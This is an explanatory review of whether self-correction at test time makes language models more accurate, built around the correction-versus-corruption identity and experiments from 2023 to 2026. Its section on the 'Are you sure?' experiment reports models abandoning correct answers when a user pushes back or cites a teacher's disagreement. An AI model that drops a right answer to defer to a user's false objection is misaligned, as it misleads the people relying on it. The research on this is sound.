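# Does self-correction at test time make reasoning models more accurate? The evidence from easy to hard problems

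## What self-correction is and how its effect is counted

Self-correction means that a language model changes its own earlier answer or reasoning while working on a problem. Its weights, the numerical settings it acquired in training, stay the same. The idea rests on the plausible guess that mistakes are easier to recognise than to avoid. For example, a model that makes a multiplication error may catch it when rereading its work. But rereading can also lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and published experiments have reported gains, losses and almost no effect.

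A language model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token takes computation. Test-time computation is the computation a model uses after training, while it answers a question. Developers train a reasoning model to use a lot of it by writing out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares systems with and without reasoning on a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. The system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" at once and then explained the clues to fit that answer. The reasoning system went through the lines, listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues and chose the coffee bean.

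The extra text can greatly improve accuracy. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam. GPT-5.1 scored 8.8% with reasoning switched off, when it wrote an average of 13 tokens per problem, and 93.2% on its high setting, when it wrote 6,587. The gap shows that working a problem out helps, but comparing the two scores cannot show how much of the gain comes from self-correction.

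### Forms of self-correction

Researchers have tested self-correction in three main forms. The simplest is a prompted second look, in which a model answers a question, the experimenter sends back the question and answer with an instruction to reconsider, and the same model answers again. The requested response varies. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked some models for a new final answer, some for a verdict of KEEP or CHANGE, and some for a fresh reasoning trace followed by a short answer.

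In reflection, the model reaches a first candidate answer and re-examines it before giving a final answer, all within a single reasoning trace and without a second prompt. Words such as "Wait" often mark the start of this re-examination, but they are at best a loose guide to corrections. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning wrote "Wait" after 73.7% of partial solutions that contained a planted error, but also after 25.4% of those that contained none.

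The most elaborate form of self-correction is a loop of generating, checking and rewriting. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the early methods, describes two roles in this loop. A critic reads the problem and the draft and gives feedback, which may be a verdict of good or bad or a written comment. A refiner then uses the problem, the draft and the feedback to write a new draft. One model can fill both roles, and the loop can run many times, but the theory in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* predicts that accuracy eventually levels off at a limit.

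Results for one form of self-correction do not necessarily hold for another. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes the solution level, where a model writes whole new solutions with its earlier ones in context, from the thought level, where a single reasoning trace gets longer.

### Where the feedback comes from

In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its answer using only the problem and its own earlier text. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, separates this from revision that draws on code interpreters, proof assistants, search engines or the correct answers. Revision guided by tests is practical because a programmer can run a test suite on a real task, but revision guided by the correct answers is not, since anyone who has them doesn't need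 the model's answer.

Using an answer key to choose which answers to revise also inflates the measured gain. The procedure then revises only wrong answers, so it cannot make a right answer wrong, and accuracy cannot fall. Kamoi and colleagues found this flaw in well-known early work, including RCI prompting and Reflexion (both 2023). They also object to experiments that start from needlessly weak first answers. In Self-Refine (2023), some of the prompts for first answers contained instructions or examples that did not suit the task, while the revision prompts did suit it. Part of the measured improvement therefore comes from the better prompts.

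As a diagnostic, though, an answer key has its uses, because it separates finding an error from fixing it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), the experimenters told five models only whether their first answer was right or wrong. Accuracy rose above that of unaided self-reflection for all five, by 1.1 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and by 7.4 for GPT-4o. Many answers stayed wrong even so. (The test offered four choices, so a model that dropped its first choice and guessed would recover a third of its errors by chance.)

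### The four outcomes of a revision

Scoring each problem before and after revision places it in one of four groups: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, or wrong to wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call these cases confident, unconfident, critical and stubborn, respectively, in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. Only the right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right cases change the overall score.

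Three quantities summarise the groups. Baseline accuracy, p0, is the share of problems the model answers correctly before revision. The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right. The corruption rate, γ, is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong. Two of the settings in Zhang's study of 29 open-weight models illustrate these quantities: GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

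| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right to wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong to right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong to wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Baseline accuracy, p0 | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy after revision, p1 | 43.0% | 88.2% |
| Correction rate, c | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Corruption rate, γ | 19.1% | 5.4% |

The two models had equal correction rates, and the larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers. Yet its accuracy fell while the smaller model's rose by 25.5 points, because Llama-3.1-70B had 2,921 right answers to lose and only 349 wrong ones to correct. The smaller model's gain should be read with caution because Zhang scored missing answers as wrong, so a "correction" may be an answer that only became readable.

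### The one-round identity

The arithmetic behind the table is short. After revision, the right answers consist of those that were right and survived, a share p0(1 − γ) of all problems, and those that were wrong and got repaired, a share (1 − p0)c. Accuracy after revision is therefore

p1 = p0(1 − γ) + (1 − p0)c

and subtracting p0 from both sides gives the change:

p1 − p0 = (1 − p0)c − p0γ

The first term is the gain from corrections and the second the loss from corruptions. Revision helps when the first exceeds the second, and rearranging gives the break-even condition:

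c/γ > p0/(1 − p0)

Reitich (2026) states the identity in this form in *Correction and Corruption* and notes that Liu and Meng derived it independently the same year. Yang and colleagues gave an equivalent version in 2024, writing accuracy after revision as a weighted sum of two rates. The identity holds by arithmetic for any set of problems scored twice by the same rule, so no experiment could refute it.

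Suppose revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and corrupts 5% of right ones, so c = 0.20 and γ = 0.05. From a baseline of 50%, the gain is 0.5 × 0.20 = 10 percentage points and the loss is 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5 points, so accuracy rises by 7.5 points. From a baseline of 90%, the gain is 0.1 × 0.20 = 2 points and the loss is 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5 points, so accuracy falls by 2.5 points. The gain and loss are equal at a baseline of 80%, because right answers then outnumber wrong ones by four to one, the same ratio as c to γ.

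The required ratio of c to γ rises steeply as baseline accuracy approaches 100%. At a baseline of 75%, c must be more than 3 times γ; at 95%, it must be more than 19 times γ. Reitich points out that because c cannot exceed 1, no correction rate at a 95% baseline can offset a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%. For example, if a model gets 950 of 1,000 problems right and self-correction corrupts one in 19 of those answers, it loses 50 right answers and must fix all 50 wrong ones to keep the same accuracy.

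Self-correction can raise one model's accuracy and lower another's on the same test. Yang and colleagues found that self-correction raised Llama3-8B from 71.0% to 78.1% on GSM8K and lowered GPT-4 Turbo from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama3-8B's ratio of c to γ was about 5.4, above the 2.4 it needed to break even. GPT-4 Turbo had a higher ratio, about 7.5, because it rarely abandoned a right answer, but its higher baseline accuracy meant it needed 14.6. Llama3-8B's gain therefore does not show that it is the better self-corrector.

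### Reading published rates

Comparing accuracy before and after revision gives only the difference between corrections and corruptions, not the number of each. Zhang's records contain two runs on GSM8K that would look much alike in a results table. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision, and no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, with 27 corrections and 31 corruptions. A better rule for when to accept a revision might help Phi-4, but it could not have helped OLMo, which made no corrections.

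Papers also use different names and denominators for these rates. A rate called repair, recovery or wrong-to-correct may be the correction rate as defined here, or it may have a different denominator. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), for example, divides both corrections and corruptions by the number of all attempts. Counted that way, the corruption rate of Llama-3.1-8B in the table above would be 3.3% instead of 19.1%, because the 44 corrupted answers would be divided by all 1,319 answers rather than by the 230 that were initially correct. Both figures are valid, but the identity requires the 19.1% figure.

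Each rate also combines two steps. A verifier, meaning whatever judges whether an answer is right, must first flag the answer, and the revision must then make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates these steps in the identity. The correction rate c is the share of wrong answers flagged times the share of those that revision repairs, and the corruption rate γ is the share of right answers flagged times the share of those that revision damages. For example, c would be 0.20 if the verifier flagged 60% of wrong answers and the reviser repaired a third of them, and γ would be 0.05 if the verifier flagged 10% of right answers and the reviser damaged half of them. The same c could also come from a verifier that misses most errors and a reviser that repairs nearly all the errors it receives, but that system would need different improvements.

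A model's c and γ also change with the prompt. Yang and colleagues varied the prompt for Llama3-8B and averaged the results over three tests. Asking the question again gave a correction rate of 29.3% and a corruption rate of 9.1%. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered them to 14.6% and 3.8%, and one that told the model to look for errors raised them to 48.7% and 32.2%. The prompts mostly affected how willing the model was to change its answers, so correcting more wrong answers also meant corrupting more right ones.

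### What "difficulty" means

Under this identity, the effect of self-correction depends heavily on baseline accuracy, which in turn depends on how hard the problems are. Researchers measure difficulty in at least three ways. Some use a human label, such as the levels from 1 to 5 in MATH (a set of high-school competition problems) or the share of students who got an exam question wrong. Others use a structural property, such as the one to five levels of nesting in the arithmetic expressions Reitich generated. The third measure is the model's own solve rate, the probability that one fresh attempt succeeds. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) estimated this rate from 2,048 attempts at each problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups.

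These measures of difficulty can disagree badly. *RIDE* (2025) compared human difficulty ratings of competition problems with language models' error rates and found a rank correlation of only 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order. In the Korean exam data of Park and colleagues, when models answered without extended reasoning, students' error rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' accuracy across problems, and the points assigned by examiners explained 15%. With extended reasoning, those figures were 18% and 5%. The number of reasoning steps can also be a poor predictor of accuracy. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators used it to label questions on Indian financial regulation as easy, medium or hard, and accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard in only three of twelve models.

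For self-correction, the solve rate is the most useful of the three measures because its average over a set of problems is the expected baseline accuracy on that set. A problem is easy by this measure if the model usually answers it correctly, so self-correction has many right answers it could change to wrong ones. Snell and colleagues also found that the solve rate predicted the benefit of extra test-time computation better than MATH's human labels did. However, estimating it requires an answer key, which a deployed model lacks. The meaning of "hard" also varies by model, and *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) argues that sorting problems into equal groups makes this worse. Qwen2.5-72B had a solve rate above 80% on 76.2% of one set of 500 MATH problems, so several of its five groups would contain problems it usually solves. That paper instead uses fixed thresholds, counting a problem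 as hard if its solve rate is below 10% and easy if it is above 50%.

Difficulty can change c and γ as well as p0, which limits what the worked example above can predict. Reitich had one model, Mistral, re-solve arithmetic problems after reading a worked solution by another, Llama 3.2, and used the measured rates to forecast accuracy on new problems. When all the new problems had the same depth of nesting, forecasts using a single pair of rates were off by 7.1 points on average, compared with 3.8 points using separate rates for each depth. Mistral had outside help, but the same error could occur when forecasting intrinsic self-correction because the arithmetic is the same.

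### Majority vote and coverage

A model that revises its answer uses computation that it could have used to start again. In parallel sampling, the model instead makes several independent attempts at the same problem, and one answer must then be chosen. One way to choose is a majority vote, also known as self-consistency, which returns the most frequent final answer. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, prefer the term plurality vote, since the winner may have less than half of the votes. For example, if five attempts give 12, 12, 15, 18 and 20, the vote returns 12 with only two of the five votes. Kamoi and colleagues exclude this method from self-correction because it doesn't refine an answer, and treat it as a baseline that self-correction should beat.

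Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, whether or not the system returns that attempt. If the correct answer in the example is 15, the problem counts towards coverage even though the majority vote is wrong. Coverage rises quickly with the number of attempts. At a solve rate of 20%, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. A majority vote on the same problem may still fail nearly every time if the model's wrong attempts tend to give the same answer.

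## Asking a model to check its answer: GPT-4 in 2023 and five newer models in 2026

In 2023, Self-Refine raised hopes that language models could improve their own work without further training. In this method, one model drafts a response, criticises it and redrafts it in a loop. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it scored 5 to 40 percentage points higher than generating a response once, depending on the task.

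On one of those tasks, revision stopped helping once the first prompt was clearer, which shows why the hopes soon faded. The model had to write a passage using all of 20 to 30 given words, such as "toddler", "plaster" and "wine". In the original experiment, revision raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that the first prompt did not clearly instruct the model to use every word, whereas the feedback prompt had it identify missing words. When they added the instruction to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of the words on its first try. Revising with Self-Refine then lowered the share to 75.1%.

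### GPT-4 reviews its arithmetic

The main experiment in the same paper used a three-step prompt on reasoning problems. The model answered a question, received the instruction "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then had to improve the answer based on the problems it had found. It could go through the review twice.

The questions came from GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts that the models had to recall from memory. Huang and colleagues chose these sets because earlier papers had reported large gains on them when using an answer key to decide which answers to revise. They ran GPT-3.5 on the full sets and GPT-4 on random samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA. The table gives accuracy in percent.

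| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Revision guided by an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

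Accuracy rose in every row with the answer key, but without it no row shows a gain after either review. GPT-3.5 had the largest drop, on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options on that test are usually somewhat related to the question, so telling a model to find problems can push it towards another option. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered at first that a thrust with a sharp sword would result in a puncture wound. On review it switched to "competition", reasoning that fencers use blunted swords.

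On GSM8K, GPT-4's score fell from 191 out of 200 to 183 after one review. Reitich worked out how many answers could have changed in each direction. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the review corrected between 0 and 9. It corrupted eight more answers than it corrected, so it corrupted between 8 and 17. The corruption rate γ was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, while the correction rate c could have been anything from 0 to 100%.

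The run with the answer key left right answers unchanged, so its rise from 191 to 195 correct answers means GPT-4 fixed exactly four of the nine wrong ones. If GPT-4 also fixed four when it reviewed its answers without the key, it must have changed 12 right answers to wrong ones.

The strength of this evidence depends on the missing counts of how many answers the review made wrong and how many it corrected. If it made eight correct answers wrong and corrected none, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. If it made 17 wrong and corrected nine, chance would do so about 17% of the time. The result is more convincing because two other models also lost accuracy on GSM8K after one review. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0%, and Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5%.

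Two of GPT-3.5's revisions show how alike a good and a bad correction can look. Both reviews began with a statement that there was a mistake. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75, allowing for them twice. On review it dropped the extra step and reached the right answer, $24. In the other problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. On review it again calculated a daily cost of $2.50, but multiplied it by 15 instead of 30 and answered $37.50.

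Telling a model to find problems implies that there are some, so Huang and colleagues also tried milder wordings. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a loss of one question in 200, and from 84.0% to 81.5% on CommonSenseQA. None of their wordings improved accuracy. They concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was right. They argue that asking for a review adds no information about the problem and may draw the model away from an answer that was already its best.

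### "Are you sure?"

Users often ask a model to check its answer in far fewer words. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had a simulated user challenge the first answers of ten models on seven classification tasks, in 67,640 conversations. They called this the FlipFlop experiment. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

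The average covers very different challenges. Even neutral questions, which are closer to intrinsic self-correction, lowered accuracy. The drop was 8.1 points after "Are you sure?" and 7.2 after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" Accuracy fell by 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?" and by 22.8 after a claim that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong. The last two contain an opinion about the answer, often a false one, so they measure deference to the user as well as self-correction.

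All ten models, however, abandoned a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they were not changing answers at random. GPT-4 abandoned 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, yet its accuracy fell by 6.4 points because 88.4% of its answers were right to begin with. Abandoning 10.4% of the right answers lowered its accuracy by about 9.2 points, while abandoning 30.3% of the wrong ones could have raised it by at most about 3.5 points.

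### When checking is easier than solving

A year later, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence in the literature that a prompted model could correct itself on general tasks using only its own feedback. They found that self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running a program, and after fine-tuning on large sets of examples, often more than 100,000. Models could generally fix an answer once they had reliable feedback about it, so the main difficulty was producing that feedback.

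The survey's one exception for prompting alone was tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to produce. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Finding a solution may take many attempts, but checking one takes a single line of arithmetic. Listing politicians born in New York is another such task, because a model can check each name separately. Kamoi and colleagues warn that many practical tasks are not like this.

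Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested the exception with newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* Their clearest case is Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT problem lists conditions such as "x1 is true or x15 is false" and asks for true and false values that meet all of them. One of their examples has 19 variables and 40 conditions. Finding suitable values can take a long search, but checking a proposed set only requires going through the list.

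They used three other kinds of task:

- BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) is a collection of 23 types of difficult puzzle and question. They scored its open-ended and multiple-choice questions separately.
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of expert-level academic questions, from which they took 200 multiple-choice ones without images.
- The word games were Wordle, Hangman and a version of Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue to point a partner towards some words and away from others.

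For SAT and the word games, the model gave an answer, then received the task and its answer again with an instruction to check the answer and keep or change it. For BBEH and HLE, the model gave an answer, wrote a critique of it, and then used the critique to write a revised answer. The model received no outside information about whether its answer was right in either procedure.

The models were Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro. The Gemini Pro results come from Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT, BBEH and Codenames, and from Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE, Wordle and Hangman, because Gemini 3 Pro Preview became unavailable partway through. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after revision.

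| | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | BBEH, multiple-choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

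Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 cells, a striking contrast with 2023. SAT produced the largest gains, as the survey's exception would suggest.

### How many right answers survived

Stav and colleagues also report the share of all questions on which a model's answer changed in each direction. On SAT, no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of questions. On BBEH and HLE, this share reached 13.25%. These shares look small partly because some models had few right answers to begin with. The table below converts them to c and γ, in that order, as percentages.

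| | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | BBEH, multiple-choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 49.7 / 6.1 | 15.3 / 24.1 | 11.8 / 35.1 | 9.9 / 63.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.7 / 0 | 13.9 / 23.6 | 19.6 / 37.9 | 12.4 / 77.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68.1 / 0.5 | 21.8 / 6.8 | 11.5 / 8.3 | 17.3 / 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 57.5 / 0.7 | 23.9 / 25.1 | 26.7 / 23.2 | 18.6 / 51.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 100 / 0 | 9.4 / 0.5 | 25.0 / 3.5 | 16.0 / 27.3 |

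The SAT results hold up well. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected nearly three quarters of its wrong answers and spoiled none of its right ones. (Gemini Pro's perfect correction rate is less impressive than it looks, since it had only seven wrong answers to correct.)

Self-checking on HLE looks much worse than the accuracy table suggests. Claude Haiku 4.5 began with 22 right answers out of 200 and lost 17 of them. Its accuracy still rose, because it also corrected 22 of its 178 wrong answers. From a baseline of 11%, a model breaks even when the share of wrong answers it corrects (c) is about an eighth of the share of right answers it loses (γ), so it can lose most of its right answers and still become more accurate.

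This is hard to call correction in the ordinary sense, because Haiku's second answer depended so little on whether its first was right. The second answer had a 23% chance of being right when the first was right, and a 12% chance when the first was wrong. It was almost as if Haiku were answering afresh, and some fresh answers to multiple-choice questions are right by luck.

Gemini Pro corrected 10.56% of the HLE questions and corrupted 9.32%, for a net gain of 1.24 points. These percentages match 17 corrections and 15 corruptions among 161 questions, so about a fifth of the answers switched between right and wrong, for a net gain of two. Stav and colleagues left out questions for which a model returned no response, which would explain why the total is below 200.

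The larger HLE gains are also less certain than they look. DeepSeek V3.1 corrected 30 wrong answers and corrupted 17 right ones, a gain of 6.5 points that the paper marks as statistically significant. But if corrections and corruptions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

### The first prompt again

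On BBEH, the prompts differed in a way that favoured revision. The first prompt for open-ended questions described the model as "a precise short-answer engine" and required the exact string or number requested. The multiple-choice version required one letter. The revision prompts allowed the model to think step by step before answering. Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts added no new information about the task, but being allowed to reason can matter as much as having more information, as the Korean exam results in the previous section show.

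Some of the BBEH gain may therefore come from reasoning that the first prompt discouraged. Consistent with this, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which reasons before answering regardless of the prompt, gained only 1.4 points on the open-ended questions, while DeepSeek V3.1 gained 11.7. But Gemini's higher baseline also left it less room to improve, so the comparison isn't conclusive. HLE doesn't have this problem because both prompts included instructions to reason step by step.

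The same difference complicates the paper's analysis of which tasks benefit most from revision. Stav and colleagues had two other language models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, rate each of the 23 BBEH task types from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. The rank correlation with the average gain from revision was 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning.

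Logic-grid puzzles known as zebra puzzles were at the top of the list, with a gain of 16.2 points. Movie recommendation, which scored low on both ratings, was at the bottom, with a loss of 4.3. Exceptions included a task about identifying geometric shapes, which needed a lot of reasoning but lost 2.1 points.

If the first prompt held back reasoning, the tasks that need the most reasoning would suffer most, which could explain the correlation with reasoning. The correlation with verifiability is harder to explain this way, because the two ratings were only weakly related (0.19). The verifiability correlation also agrees with the SAT result and the 2024 survey, but it describes averages over the five models. Individually, only three models showed a significant correlation with verifiability, and only two with reasoning. Surprisingly, baseline accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain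 across these task types (0.05).

### Second thoughts in word games

Revision is looser in word games, where many clues or guesses may be reasonable. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and game, though only five of the gains were statistically significant. The biggest gain was at Wordle, where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score rose from 0.088 to 0.275. The scale runs from 0 for failing in all six turns to 1 for guessing the word on the first.

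Claude Haiku 4.5's Codenames score fell from 0.990 to 0.889 points per game. It replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and Stav and colleagues attribute the drop to these frequent replacements. They can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0% of its clues and improved.

Mistral Large's Wordle results give a rough idea of the noise in these scores. Its score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 between two sets of games, but it changed 0.0% of its guesses on review, so revision is very unlikely to have caused the drop.

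### A wider comparison of methods

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 correction methods on its own benchmark, CorrectBench. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% to 91.7%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single call, with no revision, raised it to 92.0%. Other methods lowered accuracy. Reflexion, which has a model reflect on its failed attempts, reduced GSM8K accuracy to 67.6% when it ran without outside tools.

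The benchmark's largest gains came on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. The starting figure is suspicious because guessing among GPQA's four options would score about 25%. Some of the first answers may have failed because the scorer could not parse them. Tie and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its baseline on most tasks. They attribute this to the model already checking its work in its first answer.

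### Why 2023 and 2026 differ

On GSM8K in 2023, GPT-4 changed at most 8.9% of its right answers to wrong ones. On BBEH and HLE in 2026, the newer models had a higher corruption rate than that in 11 of 15 cases. These rates don't support the simple conclusion that models learned to correct themselves between 2023 and 2026.

Many of them gained anyway because they had fewer right answers to lose. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers on the open-ended BBEH questions and corrupted 25.1% of its right ones. Starting from 38.2%, that was enough for a gain of 5.2 points. Starting from GPT-4's 95.5%, the same two rates would have meant a loss of about 23 points. (The rates would surely be different on easier problems, but they would have to be very different to turn that loss into a gain.)

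A low baseline can't explain the SAT results. Gemini 3 Pro Preview started at 97.0%, higher than GPT-4 on GSM8K, and didn't change any correct answers to wrong ones. The task probably matters most here. Checking a SAT answer is mechanical, whereas checking a word problem means interpreting the text again, with the same chance of misreading it. But Stav and colleagues didn't test GPT-4 or use GSM8K, so both the models and the tasks changed, and their experiment can't show which made the difference.

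More recent models show mixed results on the older kinds of task. Revision lowered accuracy for the open-weight models Zhang tested in 10 of 28 settings on GSM8K, 20 of 28 on BoolQ, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from given correlations.

Better models may also have errors that are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested models on 500 harder GSM8K-style problems. GPT-3.5, which was 66% accurate, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model that was 94% accurate corrected 16.7%. Li proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes. That is plausible, but the DeepSeek figure is based on only about 30 errors, of which the model corrected about five.

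The prompts also changed. The 2023 instruction told GPT-4 to look for problems, while the critic's prompt for BBEH in 2026 told the model not to assume the answer was right or wrong, and gave it a set phrase for reporting no errors. Neutral wording seems to limit the loss of accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five revision instructions for the same first answers on BoolQ. The neutral instruction lowered accuracy the least, and more forceful instructions to switch added more corruptions than corrections. But all five lowered average accuracy, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the gains of 2026.

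The 2026 experiments also lack some controls that the earlier critics had asked for. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote over the same number of calls. When Huang and colleagues made that comparison for debate between copies of a model, debate scored 83.0% and the majority vote scored 88.2%. Stav and colleagues also did not start from the strongest possible first prompt. For example, the SAT revision prompt told the model to check every condition one by one, but the first prompt did not. Adding that instruction to the first prompt would show how much of the SAT gain depends on a second look.

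## Easy and hard problems: where revision gains and where it loses

A test's overall score can hide opposite effects of revision on easy and hard problems. Revision might correct answers to problems a model solves half the time, introduce errors on problems it nearly always solves, and do nothing for problems it never solves. Snell and colleagues framed this question in 2024 by measuring the effect of revision separately at five levels of difficulty.

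### A model trained to revise

They used PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, and competition problems from MATH, 12,000 for training and 500 for testing. Prompting alone had not made models revise well, so they fine-tuned this one (trained it further on examples of the task). For each training problem, they sampled 64 answers and built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They chose the last wrong answer to match the right one as closely as possible, character by character, so that the model would learn to edit a flawed attempt instead of starting again.

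At test time, the model wrote chains of up to 64 answers, with the four most recent answers in its context each time. Average accuracy rose gradually along the chain, even past the fourth revision, where the training examples stopped.

One chain shows this kind of repair. The task was to add f(−2), f(−1) and f(0) for f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2). The first attempt got f(−2) wrong and answered 8/3. The second corrected f(−2) to 2, but wrote 2 as 7/3 in the final addition and answered 5. The third made neither mistake and gave the right answer, 14/3.

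Another chain reached the correct answer through invalid reasoning. The model had to count the ways to seat seven people around a table if no two of three particular people may sit next to each other. It answered 840, then 216, then the correct 144. But the third attempt multiplied 3! ways to arrange the three people by 4! ways to arrange the other four, without using the rule that the three must sit apart. The correct calculation also multiplies 6 by 24, but the 6 is the number of ways to seat the other four around the table, and the 24 is the number of ways to put the three in separate gaps between them. This is a lucky answer, meaning a correct final answer that the reasoning does not support, and a scorer that checks only final answers counts it as a correction.

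In training, the model saw only wrong answers before the last one, so it never learned to leave a right answer alone. At test time, it changed about 38% of right answers to wrong ones when it next revised them. If that rate held on easy problems, always returning the revised answer would lower accuracy wherever the baseline was above about 72%, even if the model corrected every wrong answer.

Snell and colleagues therefore chose an answer from the whole chain, either by majority vote or with a verifier they had trained to score answers. A correct answer in the middle of a chain could then be selected even if a later revision changed it to a wrong one.

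### Dividing a fixed budget

Snell and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems by solve rate into five groups of 100. For each group, they varied how the model arranged a fixed number of answers. With 128 answers, for example, it could make 128 parallel attempts, a single chain of 128, or 16 chains of eight. The verifier chose the best answer within each chain and then the best of those.

The single long chain did best on the easiest problems, and a mixture of several chains did best on harder ones. The paper's explanation is that a first attempt at an easy problem is usually on the right track and needs only a small repair, while a hard problem may need a different approach, which independent attempts are more likely to find. On the hardest problems, extra answers helped very little, however they were divided among chains. For the hardest two groups, using the computation to train a model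 about 14 times larger was often better.

The experiment compared two ways of generating 128 answers, not revision with keeping the first answer, so its result for easy problems does not necessarily contradict the break-even condition, under which revision can lower accuracy most on easy problems. The verifier also limited the damage from corruptions. When a majority vote picked the answer instead, accuracy on the easier problems was about the same under any split, so the advantage of long chains there depended on the trained verifier.

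The paper's best-known figure, "up to 4x less" computation, comes from this experiment, which compared 64 answers, divided in the way that worked best for each difficulty group, with 256 parallel attempts. The verifier chose the final answer in both cases. The figure leaves out the computation used to estimate each problem's difficulty, which took 2,048 answers per problem, eight times as many as the 256 parallel attempts. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training a model to predict difficulty from the question. They also sorted the problems without an answer key, using the verifier's average score on the same 2,048 answers, and found similar trends.

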